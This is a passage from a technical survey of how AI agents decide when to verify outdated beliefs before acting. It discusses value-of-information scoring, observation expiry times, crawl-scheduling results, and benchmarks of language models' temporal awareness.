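Wang and colleagues prove that if a check is scored by how much it reduces the risk of the proposed action on average, the score is always zero before subtracting the cost of the check. For example, the expected loss from pausing backups is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 before the check. It falls to 0.061 after a report of no users and rises to 2.5 after a report of users. Weighted by the probability of each report, the average is still 0.82 × 0.061 + 0.18 × 2.5 = 0.5.

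The same thing happens for any loss and any check that doesn't itself change the world, because the agent can't expect looking to make it more optimistic on average. If it will pause the backups regardless, looking has no effect on what happens to them, and the score is −0.05 after subtracting the check's cost. A system that scored checks this way and ran only those with positive scores would never run any. The check becomes valuable once the agent is free to abstain after a bad report, since it then loses 1 instead of 2.5. A bad report comes 18% of the time, so the check saves 0.27 on average, or 0.22 after subtracting its cost.

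AMV-Guard scores checks in this second way. It first finds the cost of the best decision it could make now. It can proceed with the action only if the expected loss is no more than the cost of abstaining and two further limits are met. In the main experiment, where abstaining had a cost of 1, those limits were an expected loss of at most 0.5 and a probability of serious harm of at most 5%. AMV-Guard then works out how much each available check would lower the cost of the best decision, averaged over the possible results, and runs the check with the largest gain after subtracting the check's own cost. After each result, it updates its probabilities and repeats the calculation. If a required precondition is at least 95% likely to be false, it returns the action to the agent with the evidence. The agent can then propose something else, or may find that the task is already complete.

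An agent that looks only one check ahead can miss useful checks. Suppose a deletion is safe only if the data has no users and an archive copy exists. The agent believes both, but each belief has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. A mistaken deletion carries a loss of 20 and abstaining a loss of 1, so without further checks the agent should abstain. If a perfect check confirmed one of the facts, a 10% chance of losing 20 would remain and the agent would still abstain, so neither check has any value alone. But there is an 81% chance that two checks would confirm both facts and make the deletion safe. AMV-Guard therefore evaluates pairs of checks whenever no single check has a positive score. In development tests, this step raised the share of safe actions it allowed from 17% to 100%.

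### What happened in simulated environments

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) simulates a phone assistant with 34 tools, some of which depend on settings the user may not mention, such as cellular service. To test AMV-Guard, Wang and colleagues first ran a session in which the agent stored facts about the phone. In most cases they then secretly changed a fact, and in some they also made a check unreliable or unavailable. The agent worked from memory until it proposed an action that would change something. The researchers saved that action so that every method judged the same proposal.

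The experiment used 640 test cases and ran each three times with different random errors in the checks. The harm and approval rates below exclude 40 cases in which the agent had proposed the wrong action to begin with. In the remaining 600, two thirds of the proposed actions would have done harm. The "fixed checks" method used the same probabilities as AMV-Guard but did not revise its choice of checks as results came in.

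| ToolSandbox | Cases with a harmful action let through | Cases with any approved action carried out | Average cost of checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% | 100% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 62.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% |
| Fixed checks | 0% | 38.8% | 1.84 | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 44.2% | 1.22 | 73.9% |

AMV-Guard let through no harmful actions and spent less than the method that checked everything. That method abstained if it couldn't check a precondition, but otherwise went ahead without weighing the remaining risk. Much of AMV-Guard's advantage therefore seems to come from how it used the results of its checks.

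AMV-Guard allowed an action in only 44.2% of cases because most of the original proposals were unsafe. It approved all the safe ones, which made up a third of the total. In another 11% of cases, it rejected the agent's first proposal but approved a new one. In 31.8% of cases, the agent finished after receiving the evidence, without carrying out an approved action. AMV-Guard abstained in the remaining 24%.

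Completion rates are a poor measure of safety. Without any checks, 68.2% of runs completed the task and 68.8% did some harm, so at least 37% of runs did both. With AMV-Guard, 7% of runs across all 640 cases still did harm, because the agent sometimes proposed an action that was wrong for reasons other than an outdated fact.

With another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, task completion fell from 77.2% without checks to 70.2% with AMV-Guard, although AMV-Guard again let through no harmful actions among those it could evaluate.

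A separate experiment kept the agent's memory and action the same and varied only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard ran checks in 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. At the high level, it prevented all the harmful actions, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let them through in 64.2% of cases. At the medium level, both versions let harmful actions through in 64.2% of cases. An agent that weighs losses this way will accept some harm when the loss is rated as moderate, so whoever sets the loss values also decides which harms the agent will risk.

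Wang and colleagues then tried the decision rule in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use 457 functions across nine simulated everyday apps. They ran 100 tasks, once with accurate memory and once with stale memory. They treated all of an action's preconditions as a single fact with a single check, so this experiment didn't test how well AMV-Guard finds preconditions or chooses among several checks.

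| AppWorld | Cases with a harmful action let through | Safe actions let through | Average cost of checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 18.9% | 100% | 0 | 35.5% |
| Check everything | 6.3% | 54.7% | 5.60 | 11.0% |
| Fixed checks | 8.4% | 72.6% | 2.66 | 30.5% |
| AMV-Guard | 7.9% | 70.5% | 2.09 | 28.0% |

Checking everything prevented about two thirds of the harmful actions, but it also blocked almost half of the safe ones, and the agent completed only 11% of its tasks. AMV-Guard prevented nearly as much harm with less than half as much checking. It still blocked about three in ten safe actions, and task completion fell from 35.5% to 28%. With only 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the 28% figure is 20.5% to 36.5%, so the true loss in completed tasks could be quite different. The difference between AMV-Guard and fixed checks could easily be due to chance.

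Frequent checking can increase task completion. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) had an agent test every action that would change something in AppWorld. The agent first states what the action should achieve, then lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and only then looks for evidence. For instance, before splitting a dinner bill among everyone on the invitation, it might look for messages from people who cancelled. On 417 difficult tasks, the success rate rose from 58.4% without these tests to 84.7% with them.

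The two experiments used different models and tasks, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. The systems also handled uncertainty differently. Oh and colleagues' agent wrote a replacement when it found evidence against an action, but went ahead despite doubts it couldn't resolve. Wang and colleagues' check-everything method abstained when it couldn't check a precondition. This difference matters because discovering an error is worth more when there is a good alternative, such as the driver's detour in the route example. Similarly, an agent that can correct the recipient of a payment gains more from discovering an error than one that can only cancel the payment.

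### Where the probabilities and losses come from

All these calculations need numbers that an agent rarely has. It may believe that "volume has no users" without knowing that the belief has a 10% chance of being wrong, and its own confidence may be a poor substitute for that number. When Wang and colleagues gave AMV-Guard the raw confidence attached to each belief, it never ran a check and let through harmful actions in 65.8% of cases.

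They then trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a stored fact was wrong, using features such as its age, its source and the number of other records that supported or contradicted it. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often the predictions come true, fell from 0.319 to 0.082. In a single pass over the proposed actions, AMV-Guard blocked every harmful one and allowed every safe one. With a tenth of the training data, it let through harmful actions in 3.4% of cases and blocked 14% of safe actions.

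These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The training and test cases came from the same set of deliberate changes, so the model could learn how often the researchers had made a fact false. A company would have to collect its own records of which stored facts turned out to be wrong, and those records would become less useful if the pattern of changes shifted.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a language model makes good use of such probabilities. In the simplest game, one of three boxes contains a prize. The model can open a box to check it, which shrinks the reward, or commit to a box straight away. The small model Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 23% of games without the probabilities and in 94% with them. The 23% partly reflects missing information, since nobody could consistently play well without knowing the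 odds. The 94% shows that even a small model can weigh the benefit of a check against the smaller reward, but it needed to reason first. With reasoning turned off, it followed the best strategy in only 20% of games, even with the probabilities.

The benefit was much smaller on more realistic tasks. When the model chose whether to look up answers to trivia questions, Ding and colleagues reduced the calibration error of its stated confidence from 0.618 to 0.029, but the average reward, which counts correct answers minus a discount for lookups, rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. In a file-reading task, a model trained directly on the reward always ran a test before its first attempt, regardless of how much a test reduced the reward compared with an attempt. Models that received estimates of the likely file format adjusted how often they tested.

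Even after correction, a model's stated confidence may leave out some of the information the model has. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares the probabilities that models give for medical diagnoses with the decisions they make. The decisions reveal relevant information that the stated probabilities leave out. A system that bases its checks only on stated confidence would miss that information.

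Losses are harder to estimate because serious accidents are rare and some damage is hard to quantify. Wang and colleagues estimated most of their losses from simulated outcomes, which don't include harm to a company's reputation or delayed effects. Without simulated outcomes, a person has to set the losses by hand, and they warn that a badly chosen loss can change when the agent proceeds or declines without anyone noticing.

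The best decision often stays the same over a wide range of estimates. In the volume example, if the chance of error is 5% instead of 10%, the agent should check when the loss is between about 4.2 and 162. At 20%, it should check when the loss is between about 1.7 and 34. So for any loss between 4.2 and 34, checking is right at all three error rates. An agent that can only sort actions into trivial, moderate and disastrous could still make many of these decisions correctly, because more precise estimates matter mainly near the boundaries.

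Some systems check after particular events instead of using probabilities. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent check whether its current goal is still useful and feasible when it starts the goal, after a failure, and after an important change in the environment. Together with a procedure for diagnosing repeated failures, this raised success on AppWorld by up to 22 percentage points over an ordinary agent loop. But each check is another call to the language model, based on the history and the latest observation. If the only evidence about the volume is the 10:00 listing, the agent would still miss that the colleague attached the volume at 10:40 unless the model requested a new listing.

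## How long an observation can be relied on

The calculations for deleting a volume used a 10% chance that "volume has no users" was wrong. An agent can estimate this chance from the age of its last observation if it knows roughly how often such a fact changes.

Suppose outside changes arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate λ (a Poisson process). The probability that none has arrived after time *t* is exp(−λ*t*), so a belief of age *t* is false with probability 1 − exp(−λ*t*). If volumes like this one come into use once every ten hours on average, the 10:00 listing has a 9.5% chance of being wrong at 11:00. After ten hours the chance is only 63%, because some ten-hour periods have no changes and others have several.

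### Expiry times

A perfect check, which lets the agent abstain whenever the belief is false, pays for itself once the probability of error exceeds this threshold:

cost of check / (loss from a wrong action − cost of abstaining)

The observation expires when its probability of error reaches the threshold, which happens at age

*t* = −ln(1 − threshold) / λ

Suppose again that the loss is 0.05 for a check and 1 for abstaining. If the wrong action loses 2, the threshold is 5%, and the chance that the listing is out of date reaches it after about 31 minutes. If the wrong action loses 20, the threshold is 0.05/19, or 0.26%, and the chance reaches it after about 95 seconds. At 10:10 the agent could still use the listing for the first action but should look again before the second. A single rule such as "look again after ten minutes" would make the agent check too early for the first action and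 too late for the second.

| How often the fact changes | Loss of 2 | Loss of 20 | Loss of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 3 minutes | 9 seconds | 1 second |
| Once every ten hours | 31 minutes | 95 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Once a week | 8.6 hours | 27 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Once a year | 19 days | 23 hours | 2.2 hours |

Some of these periods are shorter than the time a language model takes to produce its next command, so a repeated observation would also expire before the agent could use it.

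The expiry time is almost inversely proportional to the rate of change, so an agent that underestimates the rate by a factor of three will trust observations for about three times as long as it should. This does little harm near the threshold. With a loss of 20, acting on a 285-second-old listing is only about 0.1 worse on average than checking it first, while acting on an hour-old listing is about 1.8 worse.

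### Where the formula fails

The formula treats every change as permanent, but some facts change back. Suppose a volume comes into use once every ten hours and each use lasts two hours on average. As the listing ages, the chance that the volume is in use levels off at 17%. This makes little difference to the expiry times, which rise from 31 to 36 minutes for a loss of 2 and by less than a second for a loss of 20. It matters more for very old beliefs. After 30 hours, a check is still worthwhile if changes can reverse, whereas if they were permanent, the volume would be so likely to have users that the agent should abstain without checking.

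Bursts of changes cause larger errors. Suppose colleagues reorganise the storage volume in a one-hour maintenance window every 100 hours, making ten changes on average each time. The average rate is still one change per ten hours, but the listing doesn't go out of date for 99 of every 100 hours. During the window, for a loss of 2, it expires after 18 seconds instead of 31 minutes. An agent that knows about the window should use a different rate inside it. One that doesn't know should treat an unexpected change as a sign that related facts may be changing too.

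Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, tested on real web pages the assumption that changes occur at random. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the pattern expected under that assumption. They visited each page only once a day, so they couldn't detect bursts of changes within a day.

When only the agent can change a fact, how long an observation stays reliable depends on which commands the agent has run since, not on how much time has passed. For example, if nobody else can modify a storage volume, an old file listing plus a complete record of the agent's own commands may stay reliable for months.

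The agent also needs to know the rate of change, which is hard to estimate from a short history. Suppose it has monitored a volume for ten hours and seen no changes. That would still happen 5% of the time at a rate of 0.3 changes an hour, so the agent can't confidently rule out rates up to about that level. At 0.3 an hour, a listing can be relied on for 32 seconds if acting on an outdated one would mean a loss of 20. Occasional checks provide even less information than continuous monitoring, because several changes between two checks look like one change, or like none if the fact has changed back. Records from many similar volumes would give a better estimate, provided those volumes change at similar rates.

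Finally, the agent needs to know when the observation was made and how much time has passed since. A summary may have left out the time of the observation, and a language model may lack a sense of elapsed time.

### Dividing a limited number of checks

An agent that looks after hundreds of volumes may not be able to renew every listing before it expires. Search engines have a similar problem, because they answer queries from stored copies of web pages that other people keep editing. Cho and Garcia-Molina worked out how to divide a fixed number of visits among the pages to keep as many copies as possible up to date, averaged over time.

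Suppose a page changes at rate λ and a search engine visits it at regular intervals, *f* times per unit of time. With *r* = λ/*f*, the engine's copy is up to date for a fraction (1 − exp(−*r*))/*r* of the time. If the engine visits as often as the page changes, its copy is up to date 63% of the time. Reaching 80% takes about two visits per change. Choosing a page at random for each visit, instead of visiting each page at regular intervals, reduces the 63% to 50%.

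It might seem sensible to check a fact nine times as often if it changes nine times as often. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that, when rates of change differ, checking in proportion to them keeps fewer copies up to date than checking everything equally often. Suppose the agent can make ten checks a day on two volumes, one of which changes nine times a day and the other once a day. Their formula gives:

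| Checks a day (busy volume, quiet volume) | Busy volume up to date | Quiet volume up to date | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 (in proportion to change) | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 5 and 5 (equal) | 46% | 91% | 69% |
| 7 and 3 (best whole-number split) | 56% | 85% | 71% |
| 0 and 10 | 0% | 95% | 48% |

A check gives the agent correct information only until the next change. On average, that is 2 hours 40 minutes for the busy volume and a day for the quiet one, so the first check is worth more on the quiet volume. Each further check on the same volume adds less because the agent more often finds that nothing has changed. The quiet volume therefore shouldn't get all ten checks.

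When checks are scarcer, the best policy is to stop checking the facts that change fastest. In one of Cho and Garcia-Molina's examples, five items change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the engine can make five visits a day in total. Under the best policy, it visits the items that change two and three times a day about 1.35 times each, and never visits the one that changes five times a day.

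To estimate how much this matters in practice, they visited about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day for four months. They used the observed rates of change to predict what share of the copies in a collection of 100 million pages would be up to date if each page were visited once a month on average. The share was 12% when pages were visited in proportion to how often they changed, 57% when all pages were visited equally often, and 62% under the best policy. Equal checking therefore achieves most of the possible gain, and unlike the other two policies, it doesn't require the agent to estimate rates of change.

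The best policy depends on which errors matter. When Cho and Garcia-Molina minimised how long copies had been out of date, rather than the number out of date, the best policy for the same five items was to visit them all almost equally often, from 0.84 times a day for the slowest-changing to 1.09 for the fastest. Their calculations treat every page as equally important. If importance varies and checks are very scarce, the value of a check is roughly the fact's importance multiplied by the average time between changes. The busy volume would then have to be nine times as important as the quiet one to be checked first.

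A search engine has to answer from its stored copy of the web, but an agent can often wait to look up a fact until it needs it. If a fact changes too fast to track, the agent may do better not to store it and to check it just before acting. Scheduled checks are more useful for facts that the agent has to watch over a long period, such as early signs that a plan is failing.

### Waiting for a notification

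An agent that polls, or checks on a schedule, often finds that nothing has changed. Alternatively, the system that holds the fact can notify the agent when the fact changes.

*Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Bernhardsson and Åström, 1999) compares two controllers that try to hold a randomly drifting quantity at zero. The periodic controller measures the quantity and adjusts its correction every *h* units of time. The event-based controller acts only when the quantity has moved a distance *d* from zero, and then resets it to zero. In the simplest case, these resets happen every *d*² units of time on average, so setting *d*² = *h* makes both controllers act equally often. The average squared distance from zero is then 0.79*h* with periodic control and 0.17*h* with event-based control, a ratio of 4.7. Part of this advantage comes from the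 event-based controller's ability to reset the quantity instantly. If the periodic controller could do the same, the ratio would still be 3.

The same idea works for facts that have some slack. If the archive has 900 GB free and the copy needs 200 GB, the agent doesn't need to know about every file someone adds. A message when free space falls to 300 GB would be enough.

Event-based control reduces the number of corrections, but something still has to monitor the quantity continuously. The cloud provider can do this for the volume because every request to attach it goes through the provider's systems. A real system also needs a minimum time between events. *Sporadic control of first order linear stochastic systems* examines two schemes with this limit and finds that they can still outperform periodic control.

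Notifications can be useful even if some are missed. If the provider reports 99% of attachments and misses the rest at random, unreported changes occur at a hundredth of the original rate. For a loss of 20, an agent that has received no message can then rely on its listing for about 2.6 hours instead of 95 seconds. But this calculation fails if the connection can break without the agent noticing, because the agent would then miss every later change. A regular "still connected" message would limit how long a break could go unnoticed.

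Sometimes the sender doesn't have enough power to report every change. *The Age of Incorrect Information* (Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues, 2019) looks for the best time to send updates over an unreliable connection under such a limit. Its measure is zero while the receiver's belief is correct, and otherwise equals the time since the belief was last correct. Engineers often try to minimise the age of the receiver's latest information instead, but age keeps increasing even while that information is still correct. Counting errors doesn't account for how long each one has lasted, so a monitor's wrong belief that an overheating machine is at a normal temperature counts the same after 100 steps as after one.

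To keep this measure low with limited transmissions, the sender should wait until the receiver has been wrong for a certain number of steps, then send updates until one arrives and corrects the belief. Waiting saves messages because some facts change back by themselves. In a simulation where the sender could transmit in 12% of steps, the measure averaged 4.4 under this rule, compared with 5.9 for a sender that transmitted equally often without waiting for errors to persist. The advantage over a policy that minimised age was larger when the fact changed less often, because that policy then sent more messages that only confirmed what the receiver already knew.

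An agent that polls can't follow this rule, because it would need to know the truth before checking. The sender needs to know both the truth and what the receiver believes, so Maatouk and colleagues have the receiver acknowledge each update. A cloud provider knows who is using a volume but usually doesn't know what an agent has written in its notes. The measure also suits the overheating machine better than the deletion, because damage to the machine grows the longer the monitor is wrong, while a false belief about the volume does no harm until the agent acts on it.

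### Choosing checks with a language model

EnvProbe, Song and Cai's system for choosing which beliefs to check, scores each belief from 0 to 1 on importance, link to the next action, age and uncertainty, then adds up the four scores. The agent checks the belief with the highest total if that total is at least 1.5 and it has checks left. Otherwise, it takes the next step of its task. In the main tests, the agent had 30 steps and could use up to seven for checks.

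Song and Cai built three simulated worlds: rooms with movable objects and locks, software tools that depend on one another, and a network of routes that open and close. They call the facts about locations and routes spatial, and the facts about tools procedural because these change mostly through the agent's own actions. In the tool world, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end with EnvProbe, compared with 31.3% when the agent checked at regular intervals. In the two spatial worlds combined, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%.

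In the tool world, removing the importance score alone lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points. Removing only the score for the link to the next action lowered it by 12.1 points, while removing only the age score lowered it by 2.6. Removing both the age and uncertainty scores raised accuracy by 6.0 points compared with using all four scores.

This doesn't show that age is useless. EnvProbe used the model's estimate of how long ago it had checked each belief, although the surrounding program could have kept an exact count. It also scored beliefs of the same reported age equally, however quickly they changed, while the expiry formula depends on age multiplied by rate of change. And Song and Cai ran this test in the world where facts mostly change through the agent's actions, which makes age a poor guide.

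The comparison with regular checks also has a weakness. By Song and Cai's count, none of EnvProbe's checks in the tool world corrected a wrong belief, compared with 29% of randomly chosen checks. They attribute this to a scoring problem with facts that had no value yet. If they are right, the accuracy figures may still be sound, but we can't use the count to confirm that better-chosen checks caused the improvement. The evidence is clearer in the spatial worlds, where 73.5% of EnvProbe's checks corrected an error, against 55% of random ones.

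Oddly, agents that never checked anything also did well in the spatial worlds. Song and Cai compare them with agents that checked whichever of the model's beliefs was most uncertain. Their table lists accuracies of 38.7% and 35.2% for these two policies, both higher than EnvProbe's 34.1%, but it is unclear which figure belongs to which policy. Another row appears to list the uncertainty-based policy at about 31% in the same worlds, so the figures may come from different runs, or one may be a mistake.

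If the result is real, it might be because a check uses up a step to update one belief, whereas an agent that enters a room may see several objects and update several beliefs at once. Timing could also contribute, because Song and Cai measured accuracy at the end of the run, when facts that the agent had checked early could have changed again. They offer no explanation. The version without the age and uncertainty scores beat every baseline in these worlds, but the results show only that the full score beats regular checks, not that it beats making no checks.

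Even with the best of these scores, fewer than half of GPT-4o mini's beliefs in the tool world were correct at the end. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes about the effects of its own actions. Outside changes would then cause a larger share of its errors, and age might become a more useful signal.

### When many checks fall due at once

If an agent lists 500 volumes at 10:00 and assigns them all the same rate and loss, all 500 listings expire at once. This is harmless if one new listing can renew them all, but not if a person must approve each volume separately. Scheduled checks can also bunch up. According to *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025), an efficient method for finding the best visiting rates produces an uneven total load, so a search engine needs enough capacity for the peaks.

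Outside events can cause much larger peaks. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's driverless cars responded. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The trade publication IoT Insider reports that human support teams answer these requests. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived close together that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion, and Waymo temporarily paused its service in the area.

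Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights. It doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so it is unclear how much the backlog contributed.

Suppose 1,000 agents each ask a person for confirmation once every ten hours, at random times, and each answer takes a minute. That makes about 100 requests an hour, which three people can easily handle. If one event makes all 1,000 agents ask at once, the same three people need more than five and a half hours to answer them.

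Waymo responded by giving every car information about power cuts so that it could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The cars' requests had a common cause, so one piece of information could make many of them unnecessary. Similarly, an agent could check whether a storage migration is under way before asking about 500 volumes one by one. But fewer confirmations also mean fewer chances to catch a mistake, and Waymo doesn't explain how it weighed that risk.

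A backlog also changes the expiry calculation, because waiting raises the penalty for each check. If that penalty rises from 0.05 to 0.5, with the loss held at 20, the volume listing can be relied on for 16 minutes instead of 95 seconds. A backlog can also make abstaining more harmful. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each car's request separately.

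## Whether language models notice that information is out of date

An expiry time helps an agent only if the agent knows how old its observation is and acts on that knowledge. At 11:00, a language model could avoid wrongly deleting the storage volume in several ways. It could notice that the listing is an hour old and request a new one. It could infer that the listing is out of date from indirect evidence, such as a colleague's message at 10:50 that the customer database has finished moving to its new disk. If its context already contained both the old note "volume unused" and a notification that a server is using the volume, it could act on the notification. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, and a model that is good at one can be poor at another.

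### Knowing that time has passed

A language model has no clock. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, a 2026 study of how models estimate their own running time, explains that a model can receive timestamps in its prompt but can't observe its own speed or how long it has been generating text. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. The model also can't tell how long a tool or user took to respond, so the surrounding program has to supply the time.

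Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether supplying it is enough. Their dataset, TicToc, covers 76 scenarios, from airline baggage rules to hotel rooms and stock prices. In each conversation, the agent looks something up or changes something, and the user later makes a request that depends on whether the earlier result still holds. The user might repeat a question, compare two items the agent looked up separately, or retry a booking that failed. The researchers wrote example conversations by hand and had GPT-4o generate more. They removed flawed conversations, first with GPT-4.1 and then by hand, which left 1,864.

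Each conversation came in three versions that differed only in the time before the user's last message. The average gaps depended on how quickly the facts change:

| Type of fact | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-changing, such as baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderate, such as hotel rooms | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast-changing, such as stock prices | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

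For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool or answer from what it already had. They could also say they were unsure but leaned one way. The researchers rejected submissions from people who repeatedly wanted a tool call after a short gap but not after a longer one. Of the original 5,592 versions, they kept the 3,016 with a clear preference, so the test leaves out almost half, where people were less certain.

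A model's score averages how often it called a tool when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when people wanted that. A model that always calls a tool, or never does, scores 50%. Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models from OpenAI and the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation look identical, so models could hardly do well, and the best score was just over 55%. When every message had a timestamp, some of the larger models improved, but none scored above 65%.

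Most models responded to timestamps by calling tools more often, even when people preferred a direct answer. Trouble subtracting times explains little of this, since adding the elapsed time in words, such as "2 minutes passed", made no difference to most models and raised the others' scores by at most 4 points.

Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar. They may be estimating elapsed time from the number of turns, which would mislead an agent that runs forty quick commands in a minute and then waits an hour for one slow command.

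Qwen3 models seem to have rarely considered time. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts they wrote before answering contained a timestamp, and at most 16% contained any word related to time. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed instructions with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but did little for most other models. Asking a model how unsure it is may not help either, as Song and Cai found in their tool world.

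Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 50 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 26. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the response that people preferred and less likely to give the alternative. They required a larger difference between the two when the human judges agreed more strongly. All five models improved greatly on kinds of task they hadn't been trained on.

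This shows that even small models can learn to make these decisions as people do, but people's preferences are only a rough guide to when a check is worth making. The judges didn't know whether the facts had changed or how serious an error would be. A model that learned their average preference could still check too rarely before deleting a volume, when even a 95-second-old listing may already be too old to rely on.

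*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) studied easier decisions, in which the prompt states the relevant time limit, such as whether to reuse a stored result that expires after a certain period. Given four options, Qwen2.5-3B chose correctly about 37% of the time, whether or not the prompt gave the elapsed time. A version trained on prompts that included the elapsed time scored 99%. Another version, trained with the elapsed time fed directly into its internal activations, scored 93%, but only 55% when the researchers set that signal to zero. When they supplied the wrong time, it usually chose the action that would have been right for that time. The researchers consider ordinary code more reliable for simple expiry rules.

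Newer models are better at finding out the date. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, a November 2026 study of agents returning to a conversation after a break, tested five models. Four of them, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, answered at least 69 of 70 basic date questions correctly. The models whose reasoning was visible called a clock tool in 93.5% of responses when the user's message didn't include the date, compared with 17.9% when it did. These models can therefore recognise that they need the date and get it. But a returning user gives the model a reason to think about the date, which an agent that has spent an hour editing files may not have. An agent that knows the date may also still not look up the facts again.

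Strong agents still have trouble when the world changes while they work. In *Words to World* (2026), agents managed a simulated home that kept changing as they observed and reasoned. Claude Code with Opus 5 met every timing requirement on 10 of 15 tasks, and Codex did so on 8 with either OpenAI's Astra model or Sol. The tasks also involved scheduling future actions, so outdated beliefs may not explain all the failures.

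### Seeing that new evidence overturns an old belief

An agent that doesn't look again may still receive evidence of a change. *STALE* tests whether models notice when that evidence is indirect. In one of its examples, a user says that they love their daily ten-mile bike ride to the office. Some time later, the user complains that a doctor wants them to keep a leg cast on for at least six more weeks. They never say that they have stopped cycling. The model then gets three questions, each in a separate run:

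- The direct question is whether the user still commutes by bike. A correct answer recognises that this may no longer be true.
- The question with a false assumption mentions the user's daily ride and asks for a new scenic route for tomorrow. A correct answer challenges the assumption.
- The ordinary request comes from the user, who has a meeting at the office and wants to know the best way to get there. A correct answer suggests something like a taxi, without any reminder about the leg or the bike.

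The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, which language models wrote and human experts checked. Each is spread over 50 conversations totaling about 150,000 tokens, and most of the conversations are unrelated to the change. In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user lives in Seattle and later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, the later remark concerns something else that makes the old belief false, as the leg cast does. The table averages the two halves.

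| Model | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 22% | 63% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59% | 4% | 31% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 0% | 6% | 8.7% |

Weak models may have failed to find the relevant remarks in such a long history. That can't be the main reason for Gemini's mistakes when both remarks concerned the same fact, because it recognised the change in 92% of those scenarios when asked directly but rejected the false assumption in only 30%. An agent's instructions often contain assumptions of this kind. For example, "Delete the unused volume" assumes that nobody is using the volume, and an agent that would correctly answer "Is anyone using it?" might still delete it.

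Some answers that *STALE* counts as wrong are defensible. A question about tomorrow's cycling route comes after the remark about the cast, so a model could take it as a sign that the user has recovered. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing question dates at which the newer fact should still apply. Other scenarios require a shaky inference. In one, the user is used to life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in their boot during dry heat. The model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday.

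Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 date from early 2026, and later models may do better, but there is some evidence that the problem with false assumptions persists. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested DeepSeek-V4-pro on a different set of 100 cases in which new evidence replaced an old fact. With an ordinary memory search, the model correctly answered 95% of questions about the current situation, but only 28% of questions that assumed the old fact was still true.

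### Acting on the newer fact

Sometimes the model has both the old and the new fact in front of it and only needs to choose between them. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested this with tasks such as booking a meeting room. A dated calendar entry in the prompt always gives the right room, Room B. Only the agent's memory varies:

| Condition | What the memory contains | Correct action |
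|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | Book Room B |
| Accurate memory | "Meeting in Room B" | Book Room B |
| Stale memory | "Meeting in Room A" | Book Room B |
| Conflicting memory | Both rooms | Book Room B |

Hu and Ramachandran treat the calendar as an authoritative tool, but its entry is fixed text in the prompt. The experiment therefore tests how a model chooses between two facts, not whether it would check the calendar again. They ran 150 scenarios with a calendar entry and another 150 without one, where the model had only its memory. The next table shows how often four versions of Qwen3 followed a stale memory. The last column covers notes the researchers altered to look as current as possible.

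| Model size (parameters) | No calendar | Calendar and a plain old note | Calendar and an old note that looks current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 92% | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 99% | 0% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 100% | 0% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The "no calendar" results are unsurprising because the models had no better information. When they could see the calendar, the three larger models completely ignored a plain, outdated note, but they were the most easily misled when the note looked current.

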